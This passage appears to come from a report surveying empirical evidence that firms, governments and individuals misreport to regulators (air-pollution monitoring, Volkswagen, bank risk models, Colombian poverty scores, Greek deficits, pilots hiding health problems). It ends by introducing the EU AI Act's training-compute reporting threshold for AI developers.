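Apperson and colleagues found more harm in an unnamed American city school district where staff had changed answers on a large scale. They identified the affected pupils by the number of wrong answers that someone had erased and replaced with right ones. These pupils later did worse than expected in reading, and the shortfall was at least as large as the effect of having a new teacher instead of one with five or more years' experience. The effect in mathematics lasted only a year. The researchers also found some evidence that pupils affected in middle school were more likely to drop out of high school. Part of the harm seems to have come from pupils missing remedial teaching because their false scores hid their need for it.

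## Regulatory reports compared with independent measurements

A satellite can measure the air around a factory over the same days as the factory's own monitor, whereas a retest can check a pupil's score only weeks after the exam. Researchers and inspectors have also checked reports on cars against road tests, reports on bank loans against actual defaults, and reports on nursing homes against hospital bills.

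### American air on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from local monitors to decide each year whether a county meets national limits on particulate matter, which is tiny particles of dust and soot in the air. If a county fails, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new factories have to install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the EPA can block almost any highway project or grant there. Between 2001 and 2013, about four in ten monitors took a reading only every sixth day. That schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily readings. The EPA published the schedule in advance, so everyone knew which days would count.

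Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on the monitored day of each six-day cycle with pollution on the other five. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight particles in the air block in each 10-by-10-kilometre square. Around 1,193 sites, pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

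Weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle, which rules out most innocent explanations. Zou also found no gap around sites where nobody had a reason to create one. These were sites that took readings every day, and more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, although the calendar continued elsewhere. Pollution near the closed sites rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. People had therefore been reducing pollution on monitored days, not just moving it to the rest of the week.

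This is padding, because the monitors correctly recorded air that was unusually clean that day. The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was more than 7% when the county was at risk of failing because the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when that month's air had been clean.

If one day in six is monitored and pollution is 7% higher on the other days, the true annual average is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1.07, or about 1.058 times the recorded one. A county with this gap all year that recorded 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre would have averaged about 15.3, above the limit of 15 then in force. With a gap of 1.6%, only counties that recorded within about 0.2 micrograms of the limit would wrongly pass. These figures are rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air, not just the part near the ground.

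It is harder to tell who was responsible. The EPA penalises whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cutting its own emissions on monitored days. Factories also don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments see those readings, and many issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They have some discretion over when to issue them, and Zou found they were 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. But he estimates the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap.

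Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants typically run at about 60% of capacity and can move work from one day to another. Coal power plants emit more but often run around the clock, and slowing down for a day would be expensive. The pattern matches what the models of gaming ability would predict, though it is only a correlation between counties.

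More frequent readings seem to reduce the gap. Around sites that measured every third day, it was under 0.3% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Zou also discusses randomizing the measurement dates, but staff collect the filters by hand and would need to know the dates. The local governments that employ them may be the ones gaming the schedule.

### Chinese power plants

In July 2014, China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide in the chimney gases of existing coal power plants. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most of the country and to 50 in "key regions", which were highly polluted and densely populated. Plants had automatic monitors in their chimneys, and the hourly readings went to public websites.

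Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide within 35 kilometres of each plant. A satellite can't separate one plant's emissions from its neighbour's, so the researchers concentrated on 35 fairly isolated plants, each of which had at least half of the generating capacity within that distance.

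| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' reports (log points) | Change in satellite readings (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |
| Other regions | 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |

Log points are close to percentages when changes are small, but a fall of 50.9 log points is about 40%. The satellite readings should fall by less than the plants' own readings because they include sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the plants' readings and the satellite readings both fell by about 27 log points in the other regions. In the key regions, where the plants reported the largest fall, the satellite readings showed no fall.

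An increase in other polluters' emissions does not appear to have hidden a real improvement. Monitors at nearby firms outside the power industry showed no significant change, and those firms' emissions in the key regions fell slightly, if anything. Leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, made little difference to the results. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false deadline of July 2015 and found no comparable drop.

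The key regions have only 190 monthly readings, compared with 711 for the rest. The satellite estimate for them is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 log points to a rise of 20. If satellite readings had followed the plants' reports as closely as they did elsewhere, they should have fallen by about 33 log points, which is outside that range. But the fall that the plants reported is also an imprecise estimate, so the size of the gap is much less certain than it appears in the table.

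Karplus and colleagues consider misreporting plausible but can't say what form it took. Managers could have entered false readings or left out the worst hours. They could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, in which case the reported figures would have been correct but would have left out those boilers' emissions. Gaps in the data, which lasted 19 days on average, may also be evidence of misreporting. Firms said that their pollution controls had not worked properly during these gaps. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after the gaps than before, while in other regions little changed. Real repairs would also have improved reported compliance, but enough of them should have lowered the satellite readings too.

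However, plants in the key regions openly reported many violations. After the new limit took effect, only about 50% of their reported hourly readings met it. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for admitted violations, which gives a plant that can't meet the limit a reason to hide the fact, as the models of self-reporting predict.

### Chinese cities and their automatic monitors

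In Chinese cities, local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include cleaner air. Until 2012 or later, local governments also collected the pollution data and sent them to Beijing without any outside check. China then connected its monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to the central government in real time.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from 654 stations just before and just after each city made the change. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. A working paper by Greenstone and colleagues on the same data gives the increase as 35 micrograms per cubic metre and the average afterwards as 99.5, so the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

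New equipment does not explain the jump in reported PM10, because the cities kept their existing PM10 instruments and bought new ones only for pollutants they had not measured before. Satellite readings showed no jump at the time, so the air did not suddenly get worse either. The satellite data are monthly, though, so they are less precise about timing than the daily station reports.

The seasons could still have affected the comparison, because many cities made the switch on the government's deadline of 1 January, in midwinter. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the month and the weather. About half of the first group of cities and 14% of the second switched before their deadlines. A city that had been underreporting pollution could have chosen a time when pollution was about to fall, which would make the jump look smaller than the true gap. The researchers therefore also analysed the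 cities that switched on the deadline, where officials had less control over the timing.

Some of the jump may come from selective recording. Under the old rules, a city could calculate a daily average from 12 hours of readings, so it could drop the worst half of the day and still report a figure. The new rules raised that minimum to 20 hours, and the minimum for an annual average from 60 days to 324. The increase of 35 micrograms combines the effects of missing hours and invented numbers, which can't be separated using the station data.

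The gap also varied from city to city. The researchers estimated it separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. In 12 of those, the under-reporting exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to under-report more. As with insurers' risk scores, a uniform correction would therefore leave the figures for most cities wrong.

Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, which suggests people had been buying too little protection because the official figures were too low. But the government was also giving the public more information about air pollution at the time, so more accurate readings may explain only part of the increase.

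Automation may not have solved the problem permanently. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies the period after 2016, when the central government transferred data collection from the cities to outside operators. According to a discussant's slides published by ABFER, an Asian research network in finance and economics, the paper documents new collusive ties and links the reform, through public procurement, to renewed under-reporting. The operators resembled auditors who depend on the firms they audit, except that their client was a local government.

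### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

An official car test is more predictable than a six-day monitoring schedule because it follows a standard laboratory routine. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised this routine and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. The laboratory figures were accurate for the cars under test conditions, but the same cars emitted much more on the road. Zou compares this with American counties that cleaned their air on monitored days.

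Researchers exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust from cars as they drove. Zou cites their work, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the United States* (2014), as a rare case in which researchers compared their own measurements directly with official ones. Such a comparison can't prove cheating by itself, since hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can make a compliant car emit more than it did in the laboratory. Volkswagen's software was much stronger evidence of intent, because it changed how the cars ran when they were being tested.

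Carmakers can also prepare a car for a fuel-consumption test in ways that don't help its owner. Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, found that gaming of fuel-consumption ratings increased sharply after governments adopted aggressive policy reforms. They also claim that this gaming can leave car buyers better off, even though it misleads some of them.

The argument depends on the cost of complying honestly. For example, a rule might force a manufacturer to improve a car's rating. A better engine would add €1,000 to the price and save the owner €700 in fuel. Preparing the car for the test would add only €100 and save no fuel. Someone who was going to buy this car anyway loses €300 with the better engine but only €100 with the gamed rating. Other buyers choose this car because they believe the rating, and would have been happier with a different car. Those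 who found the two cars almost equally attractive lose little, while those who cared most about fuel may lose a lot.

Reynaert and Sallee estimated a model of the car market to compare these effects, and concluded that buyers benefited overall because they gained more from lower prices than they lost from bad choices. In the example, that result depends on the better engine costing more than it saves. If the engine saved €1,500 in fuel, and buyers had failed to demand it only because they gave too little thought to running costs, gaming would deprive them of a worthwhile improvement. The calculation also leaves out the effect on everyone who doesn't buy the car. Governments regulate fuel consumption to reduce carbon emissions, and gaming a rating doesn't reduce them.

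### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold less of it. Under the traditional rules, the amount required for a loan doesn't depend on the bank's own view of the borrower. A later reform let banks choose to have the requirement based on their own models of how likely their borrowers are to default. Regulators hoped this would match capital more closely to risk, but it also gave banks a reason to estimate that risk as low.

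*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans in Germany to compare banks' risk estimates with whether borrowers later defaulted. Banks systematically under-reported risk, and those with more to gain under-reported it more. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated the average shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. With a shortfall of that size, if a bank expected 1% of its borrowers to default, 1.5% to 2% would have done so.

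An unexpected recession could also make defaults exceed every bank's estimates. But the German reform took effect gradually, because supervisors approved models one group of loans at a time. According to a summary for the Cato Institute, this let the researchers compare loans that had moved to the new rules with loans that had not. The loans that had moved had a significantly lower estimated chance of default. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, even though banks assigned them lower risk weights (the percentages used to set capital). If banks had moved their safest loans first, fewer of those borrowers should have defaulted.

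That version also found that banks charged higher interest on these loans. An honest mistake in the model should have misled the people who set interest rates as well, so the higher rates suggest that somebody in the bank knew the loans were risky. This evidence is not conclusive, since interest rates also depend on competition and the borrower's collateral.

The estimates were too low even though supervisors had examined and approved these models. Such estimates are harder to check than a count of infections or accidents, in which each entry refers to something that did or didn't happen. An inspector can find a false entry by examining a single patient. But if a bank gives a borrower a 1% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the estimate could still have been right, because one in a hundred such borrowers is expected to default.

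Checking estimates against a whole portfolio works better, but it takes many loans. A bank that estimates a 1% chance of default for each of its 1,000 borrowers expects ten defaults a year. If the true chance is 1.5%, it will typically have about 15. But a bank whose estimate is correct will also have 15 or more about one year in twelve through bad luck, so a supervisor can't conclude much from one such year. With 10,000 borrowers, 150 defaults instead of 100 would be almost impossible by luck if borrowers defaulted independently. But they tend to default together when the economy is weak, so even a large bank can blame the extra defaults on a bad year. A supervisor may need several bad years of evidence to rule that out, and by then the bank may already have needed more capital than it held.

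A model also contains many choices that experts can defend. The bank has to decide how many years of data to use, whether the last recession was typical, and which borrowers to group together. It could try 20 reasonable combinations and submit the one that requires the least capital, without entering any false numbers. This is relabelling on a larger scale than a doctor's choice between "infection" and "irritation". A supervisor who challenges one choice has to show that another would be better, using data that the bank knows much better.

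Behn and colleagues also found that large banks benefited from the reform at the expense of smaller ones. A rule that relies on banks' own models favours the banks that can afford to build them, even if no bank chooses its model to gain an advantage.

### Employers' injury logs

In late 1981, workplace safety inspectors from the United States federal government and several states began checking a plant's injury records before deciding whether to inspect it. A plant with a low recorded injury rate could avoid a full inspection. This directed inspectors towards plants with more injuries, but it also gave employers a reason to record fewer of them. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) compared changes in reported injury rates before and after 1981 across states and industries, since only some used the new procedure.

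Ruser and Smith studied 3,059 plants that inspectors had not visited. They estimated that reported injury rates fell by 5–14% at plants where the procedure could apply, relative to plants where it couldn't. The range comes from four statistical models, so part of the uncertainty is about how to make the comparison.

This result is weaker than those from satellites because nobody counted the injuries independently. Plants might have reported fewer injuries because they made work safer to avoid an inspection. Employers could also have made the log look better without a false entry, by deciding that a minor cut needed only first aid or by bringing an injured worker back sooner on light duties. The comparison shows that the new procedure probably changed the records, but not how much of the change was a reporting gap.

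### Falls in nursing homes

Hospital bills provide a separate count of some injuries in American nursing homes. Homes must record serious falls in their assessments of residents, and Medicare's public website uses these records to show how often residents are injured in falls. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, notes that this may discourage homes from reporting falls, because reports could lower their quality scores.

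The inspectors looked for falls in the claims that hospitals sent to Medicare after treating residents. Hospitals file these claims to get paid and have no obvious reason to protect the nursing homes. According to a *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) by LTCCC, an advocacy group for people in long-term care, the inspectors found about 42,000 falls with major injury between July 2022 and June 2023, and the homes had left nearly 18,400 of them out of their assessments. According to LTCCC's slides on the investigation (2026), an earlier check on agencies that care for people at home found that an even higher share of such falls, 55%, were not accurately reported.

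The share of serious falls that nursing homes left unreported ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. If homes in the two places had the same number of serious falls, those in South Dakota would have reported 79 of every 100 and those in Washington 36, so the more honest or careful homes would have looked more than twice as dangerous on Medicare's website. For-profit homes, large homes and homes belonging to chains left out the largest shares.

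Carelessness could account for some of this. Falls by short-stay residents were among the least likely to appear in the records, and some of these residents may never have returned from the hospital. Staff would then have had to learn of the injury and add it to the file of a resident who had already left. The inspectors also had no comparable figures from before the website published fall rates. Perhaps homes already missed many falls when nothing depended on the record, in which case the stakes explain only part of the 43%. The comparison also omits any serious fall that didn't lead to a hospital claim, and such falls might be easier for a home to conceal.

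### Explaining a gap

An independent measurement can show how far a report is from the truth, but it may not show who caused the difference or whether they meant to. The right remedy often depends on the cause. The EPA inspector general's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) illustrates this with American air monitors, returning to the question Zou had raised. In Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand explains that the investigators used satellite and model data to estimate pollution when monitors were off.

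They found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on offline days at sites that measured every third day, where Zou had found no clear gap, and about 4% higher at sites meant to measure every day. Among the sites with worse air when offline, 18% would have switched from meeting the national limits to breaking them if the readings had included the estimated difference.

EPA OIG offers two possible explanations. Factories could read the published calendar and time their worst emissions for unmonitored days, which would be padding. State and local agencies could also switch off a monitor when they expected a bad day, which would be selective recording. Only the second could explain much of the gap at daily sites, because they have no scheduled unmonitored days. But a monitor can also break down without anyone interfering, and a wildfire or dust storm might damage it on the days when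 the air is worst. The investigators found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

The EPA agreed to a recommendation that it share the calendar only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This should make it harder for factories to time their emissions, but it can't stop an agency from switching off its own monitor. The EPA also agreed to screen sites regularly against other pollution data. That could identify a site where the air is much worse when the monitor is offline, but to find out why, someone would still have to check the monitor's maintenance log and ask who turned it off.

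## Records that decide who is admitted or excluded

Decisions about admission and exclusion are usually all or nothing, which affects who has a reason to alter a record and whether people let anyone make one at all. An agency that switches off its air monitor on a bad day improves its annual average only slightly, but a pilot who avoids the doctor may save a career, because a single diagnosis can end it.

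Suppose a government gives households a poverty score from 0 to 100, with the poorest scoring lowest. Under a graded scheme, each extra point reduces a household's yearly benefit by £20, so almost every household would gain £40 by falsely lowering its score by two points. Under an all-or-nothing scheme, every household at 47 or below receives £1,000. The same two-point change would then gain £1,000 for a household at 49 and nothing for one at 30 or 90.

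People who want to be admitted have to be measured, because a household without a score receives no benefit. They are tempted to change the figure so that it crosses the cutoff. People who have already been admitted have more reason to avoid being measured, like the clinic manager who doesn't test for a bacterium that would get the clinic struck off.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

Colombia's Census of the Poor, which ran from 1994 to 2003, scored families on their housing, utilities, education, income and household make-up. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits such as housing improvements and food for the elderly. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program that calculated the score, but municipalities interviewed the families and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained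 the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores began to bunch just below the line at almost exactly that time. In the early years there was no clear jump at 47, but from 1998 many more people scored just below the line than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years. Their 2010 working paper, which covers about 18 million people, compares these scores with ones they calculated from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody's benefits depended on those surveys, and their scores showed no jump at 47, so a change in the economy can't explain the bunching. Interviewers hadn't become better at finding poor families either, since the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant.

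When Camacho and Conover put the recorded answers through the formula, they nearly always got the recorded score, so the false entries were mostly in the answers rather than in the scores. A central office that checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong. The exceptions were crude, with four municipalities recording whole-number scores that the formula could not produce and eight accounting for most of the 14,354 families with an improbable score of zero.

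The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. One municipality had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. The interviews had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, which suggests that someone organised the fraud centrally. Overall, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 household survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The total depends on how much similarity counts as suspicious, and some of these people may really have been poor. A search for bunching can miss cases like the 45,000 identical scores of 31, because they are far from the line.

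A mayor gained votes from these scores, not insurance. Before the formula was known, many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections. Camacho and Conover's model treats interviews and false scores as two ways of winning votes. Let n be the share of interviews that the mayor schedules before the election, and p the share of people above the line whose scores the mayor lowers. If the cost of each rises with its square, the mayor's best choice satisfies

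p/n = ((1 − F)/F) × (η/c)

where F is the share of people who qualify honestly, η (eta) sets the cost of extra interviews and c sets the cost of cheating. With half the population below the line, the first fraction is 1, and only the relative costs matter. If knowing the formula cuts c to a quarter of its old value, cheating becomes four times as common relative to early interviews.

The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits this account. There is weaker evidence that the jump was smaller where newspapers and community organisations were more active. However, officials learned how to produce low scores at about the same time as residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview. Voters' demand for low scores may therefore have risen too, and the timing alone can't separate its effect from that of the officials' knowledge.

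### Greece and the 3% limit

Countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to keep their government deficit at or below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Greece's reported deficit fell from 10.2% of GDP in 1995 to 1.6% in 1999, according to an official assessment from 2000 in the CVCE archive. The assessment concluded that Greece met the budget criterion, and the ECB, the euro area's central bank, described 1.6% as "well below" the limit. The Council of the European Union then decided in June 2000 that Greece would adopt the euro on 1 January 2001.

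Four years later, Eurostat (2004), the European Union's statistical office, published corrected figures after a new Greek government began to audit the public finances.

| Year | Deficit before the 2004 corrections (% of GDP) | Deficit after them (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
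| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The corrections moved the deficit for every year from 1998 onwards from within the 3% limit to above it. Two items account for most of the change to the 1999 figure. Greece had left out military spending worth 0.86% of GDP. It had also recorded payments to state-owned companies as share purchases, which don't add to the deficit, rather than as grants, which do. Correcting these payments added another 0.73%. If either item had been left uncorrected, the 1999 deficit would still have been below 3%.

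Greece recorded its military spending incompletely. The payments to companies look more like relabelling, and Greece could point out that the European accounting rules had changed in 2000. Eurostat replied that the change had only a limited effect. European Union grants for specific projects had funded most of these payments, so they should have counted towards the deficit even under the old rules.

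Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, thinks Greece would probably not have got into the euro with more rigorous statistics. That is plausible but not certain, because the governments that admitted Greece accepted its debt of 104% of GDP when the reference value was 60%. The 3% deficit limit also can't fully explain the figures. A government that only wanted to pass could have reported 2.9%, although a lower figure leaves some room for later corrections. The understatement also continued after Greece had joined, when the limit still applied to members but could no longer keep Greece out.

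A second set of corrections came after the election of October 2009. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) says Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0% in April, then raised it to 5.6% on 2 October and 7.7% on 21 October. The report found deliberate misreporting. For example, the Greek authorities had ignored about €1 billion of hospital debts that appeared in their own survey. When Eurostat asked about hospital debts in April, the Greek health ministry certified the figures in official documents, and Eurostat approved them. Eurostat had made ten visits to check the Greek data since 2004, but it had no power to audit, and the rules relied on governments to report in good faith.

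The Commission also had doubts about the new figures. The finance ministry had told the statistical office to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to 2008 without justifying the choice of year. These debts made up half of the increase between the two October reports. The head of the statistical office complained of political interference during those weeks. Like the revisions of 2004, these came just after an election. A new government has a reason to assign as much of the deficit as it can to its predecessor's years. Those who raised the figure therefore had at least as much stake in it as those who first reported it, even if the new figure was closer to the truth.

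The deficit figure for 2009 rose from a forecast of 3.7% in the spring to 12.5% in October. Part of that increase came from the recession and extra election-year spending, so it doesn't measure misreporting. Eurostat put the actual deficit at 13.6% the following April, according to ForexLive (2010), and at 15.4% in November, according to investingLive.

### What first digits can reveal

Could anyone have noticed the problem from the Greek figures alone? Many collections of real numbers follow Benford's law, which gives the proportion that begin with the digit d as

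log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, about 18% with 2 and under 5% with 9. This is partly because a growing amount spends longer beginning with 1 than with 9. A budget item that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from 100 to 200, but only about one year to get from 900 to 1,000. People who invent numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, tested whether the economic data that European Union members sent to Eurostat for the deficit rules followed Benford's law. Among the euro countries, Greece's data deviated from it most.

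The result agrees with Eurostat's findings, but it came after the misreporting was public, and some country has to come last in any ranking. The test also can't identify which figures were wrong, by how much or in which direction. It is best at detecting invented numbers, while many of the known Greek errors involved leaving out or reclassifying real sums. If an official removes 20 inconvenient items from a list of 200 genuine ones, the other 180 may follow the law as well as before.

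The test's sensitivity also depends on how many figures are checked. In a list of 100 that follow the law, chance alone will make the number beginning with 1 vary between about 21 and 39, so a handful of false entries wouldn't show. In a list of 10,000, the test would detect a share of 31.1% instead of 30.1%, but a difference that small could have a harmless cause, such as an employer's expense rules. In a column quoted by the blog Crossing Wall Street, Harford imagines a manager who needs receipts only for expenses above £20 and so claims many of £18 and £19. Too many of the manager's claims then begin with a 1, whether or not the manager spent the money. A large deviation is a good reason to look at a country's accounts, but a small one doesn't show that they are honest. Harford also notes that the monthly returns the fraudster Bernard Madoff invented passed the test.

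### Pilots who stay away from the doctor

Pilots in the United States and Canada have to meet medical standards to keep flying. Suppose a pilot has a new symptom, and seeing a doctor would bring treatment worth £5,000 to the pilot but carry a 2% chance of ending a career worth £1 million. The expected loss is £20,000, so a pilot who thinks only of money stays away. If the same 2% chance were of losing £5,000 in pay instead, the expected loss would be £100, and the pilot would go. The 98% of pilots whose symptom would not have ended their career also stay away, because they can't know in advance that their career is safe.

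William Hoffman, a neurologist who studies pilots' health, has surveyed how many behave like this. The American survey asked whether pilots had ever done any of four things, which General Aviation News (2023) lists:

- sought informal medical advice for fear of losing their certificate
- flown despite a new physical or psychological symptom that needed evaluation
- not disclosed a prescription medicine
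- misrepresented or withheld information on a written health questionnaire for fear of losing their certificate

*Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports that 56% of 3,765 American pilots had avoided health care, as had 55% of 1,405 Canadian pilots in a separate survey. Pilots were included in these figures if they had done at least one of the things counted as avoidance.

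The headline figure combines very different acts. It counts a pilot who asks a friend with medical training about a sore knee the same as one who hides a heart condition. Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* reports that 26.8% of the pilots admitted misrepresenting or withholding information, and 7% had not reported a prescription medicine. These two acts are closer to false entries. The other two are selective recording, because they mostly prevent a record from being created.

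The pilots also chose to take part. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on social media and through Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to respond. If 30% of all pilots avoid care and they are three times as likely as the others to respond, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, of the responses will come from them. The bias could also go the other way, since someone who has lied to the regulator may not trust an anonymous form. The sample also doesn't represent airline pilots in particular, as *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, points out. The survey shows that thousands of pilots have avoided or concealed medical care, but it can't show what proportion of the whole profession has done so.

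A smaller survey, *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, found higher rates. In it, 72% of respondents reported at least one of the four behaviours, and 42.5% reported withholding information at a medical screening. The survey had 264 respondents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Accident investigators can examine a dead pilot's health without relying on what the pilot was willing to admit. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* looked at fatal accidents in 2015 in American general aviation, which excludes the airlines. It linked about 5% of them to health problems that the pilot had not reported, and described this as a minimum because tests after death can't always show whether a medicine had impaired the pilot. Pilots who crash aren't typical of pilots in general, so the 5% is a poor guide to how many living pilots are hiding health problems.

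Avoiding care can worsen people's health while making their records look better. A pilot with untreated depression appears fit in the records and may be more dangerous in the air than one who takes medicine for it.

### Drivers with epilepsy

One response to concealment is to ask someone else for the information. Many countries require doctors to notify the authorities about unfit pilots, and several American states and Canadian provinces, including Ontario, require them to report patients whose epilepsy could make driving unsafe. The employers whose reports reduced tax evasion knew what they paid, but a doctor often knows about a seizure only because the patient mentions it. A patient who could lose their licence by telling the doctor may say nothing, and the doctor then has nothing to report and can't adjust the treatment.

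*Impact of mandatory physician reporting on accident risk in epilepsy*, a 2007 Canadian study by Richard McLachlan and two colleagues, compared patients in Ontario, where doctors had to report them, with patients in Alberta, where doctors did not. It found no lower accident risk in Ontario. Patients hiding seizures from their doctors could explain this, but so could patients driving without a licence, or Alberta doctors persuading the riskiest patients to stop driving. The result gives little support to the reporting rule, but the study did not measure how many patients hide seizures because of it.

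### Protected reports of mistakes

American pilots also have a system that rewards them for reporting their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database, so the FAA doesn't learn who sent it.

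A report also gives some protection if the FAA discovers the mistake in another way. Under the FAA's policy, pilots who broke a rule by accident can avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The FAA can still record that they broke the rule. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. In the models of self-disclosure, such a report is a confession that carries almost no penalty.

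The protection encourages reports but makes their number hard to interpret. Pilots gain most from reporting a mistake when they think a controller has noticed it. Suppose that pilots stray from their assigned altitude 10,000 times in a year and report 20% of these errors, or 2,000. The next year, controllers get better warning software. Pilots make only 8,000 such errors but report 40% of them, or 3,200. Reports have risen by 60% while errors have fallen by 20%. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event, and nobody counts the events that go unreported. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. They are more useful for learning how things go wrong, since a single detailed account of a confusing runway sign may be enough to get it replaced.

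### Opposite stakes for the same pilots

The medical rules can punish a pilot for disclosing a problem, while the safety system protects pilots who report their mistakes. Pilots hide symptoms from medical examiners but volunteer information to the safety system, so a general unwillingness to admit problems does not explain the medical concealment. However, the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the stakes. A mistake is over by the time the pilot reports it, whereas an illness may continue, and lenient treatment does not make an unfit pilot safe to fly. The medical examiner also knows the pilot's name, whereas NASA removes it from safety reports. Finally, nobody knows what share of their mistakes pilots report, so they may be hiding as large a share of their mistakes as of their symptoms.

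Flight attendants don't need a pilot's medical certificate, though they must meet their airline's standards of fitness. *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (Miranda, Hoppes and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of 2,553 attendants reported avoiding health care, compared with 56% of pilots in the earlier survey. The pilot's certificate therefore can't be the only cause. Attendants may also fear for their jobs or lose pay when they are ill, and some people avoid learning about their health even with no licence at stake. This sample also came from an internet survey, so the ten-point difference may reflect who answered.

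*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, comes closer to varying the consequences of reporting while keeping the information the same. In it, 28.3% said they did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. 54% said they would report their symptoms under a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their careers. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of the guarantee, because some of the 54% would presumably have told the examiner anyway, and answering a questionnaire doesn't commit a pilot to reporting. A regulator could test that effect by offering such a procedure in some regions first and checking against pharmacy records whether pilots there declared more of the medicines they were taking.

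## What AI developers record and report, and what has been seen so far

How many rules apply to an AI model depends on the developer's record of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. As with the medical records that determine whether pilots may fly, whoever has the most to lose supplies much of the information.

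### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate the compute before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and explain how they reached the figure.

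The line is less final than Colombia's cutoff for subsidised insurance. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, though the duties apply while the Commission considers this. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the line if it judges the model equally capable.

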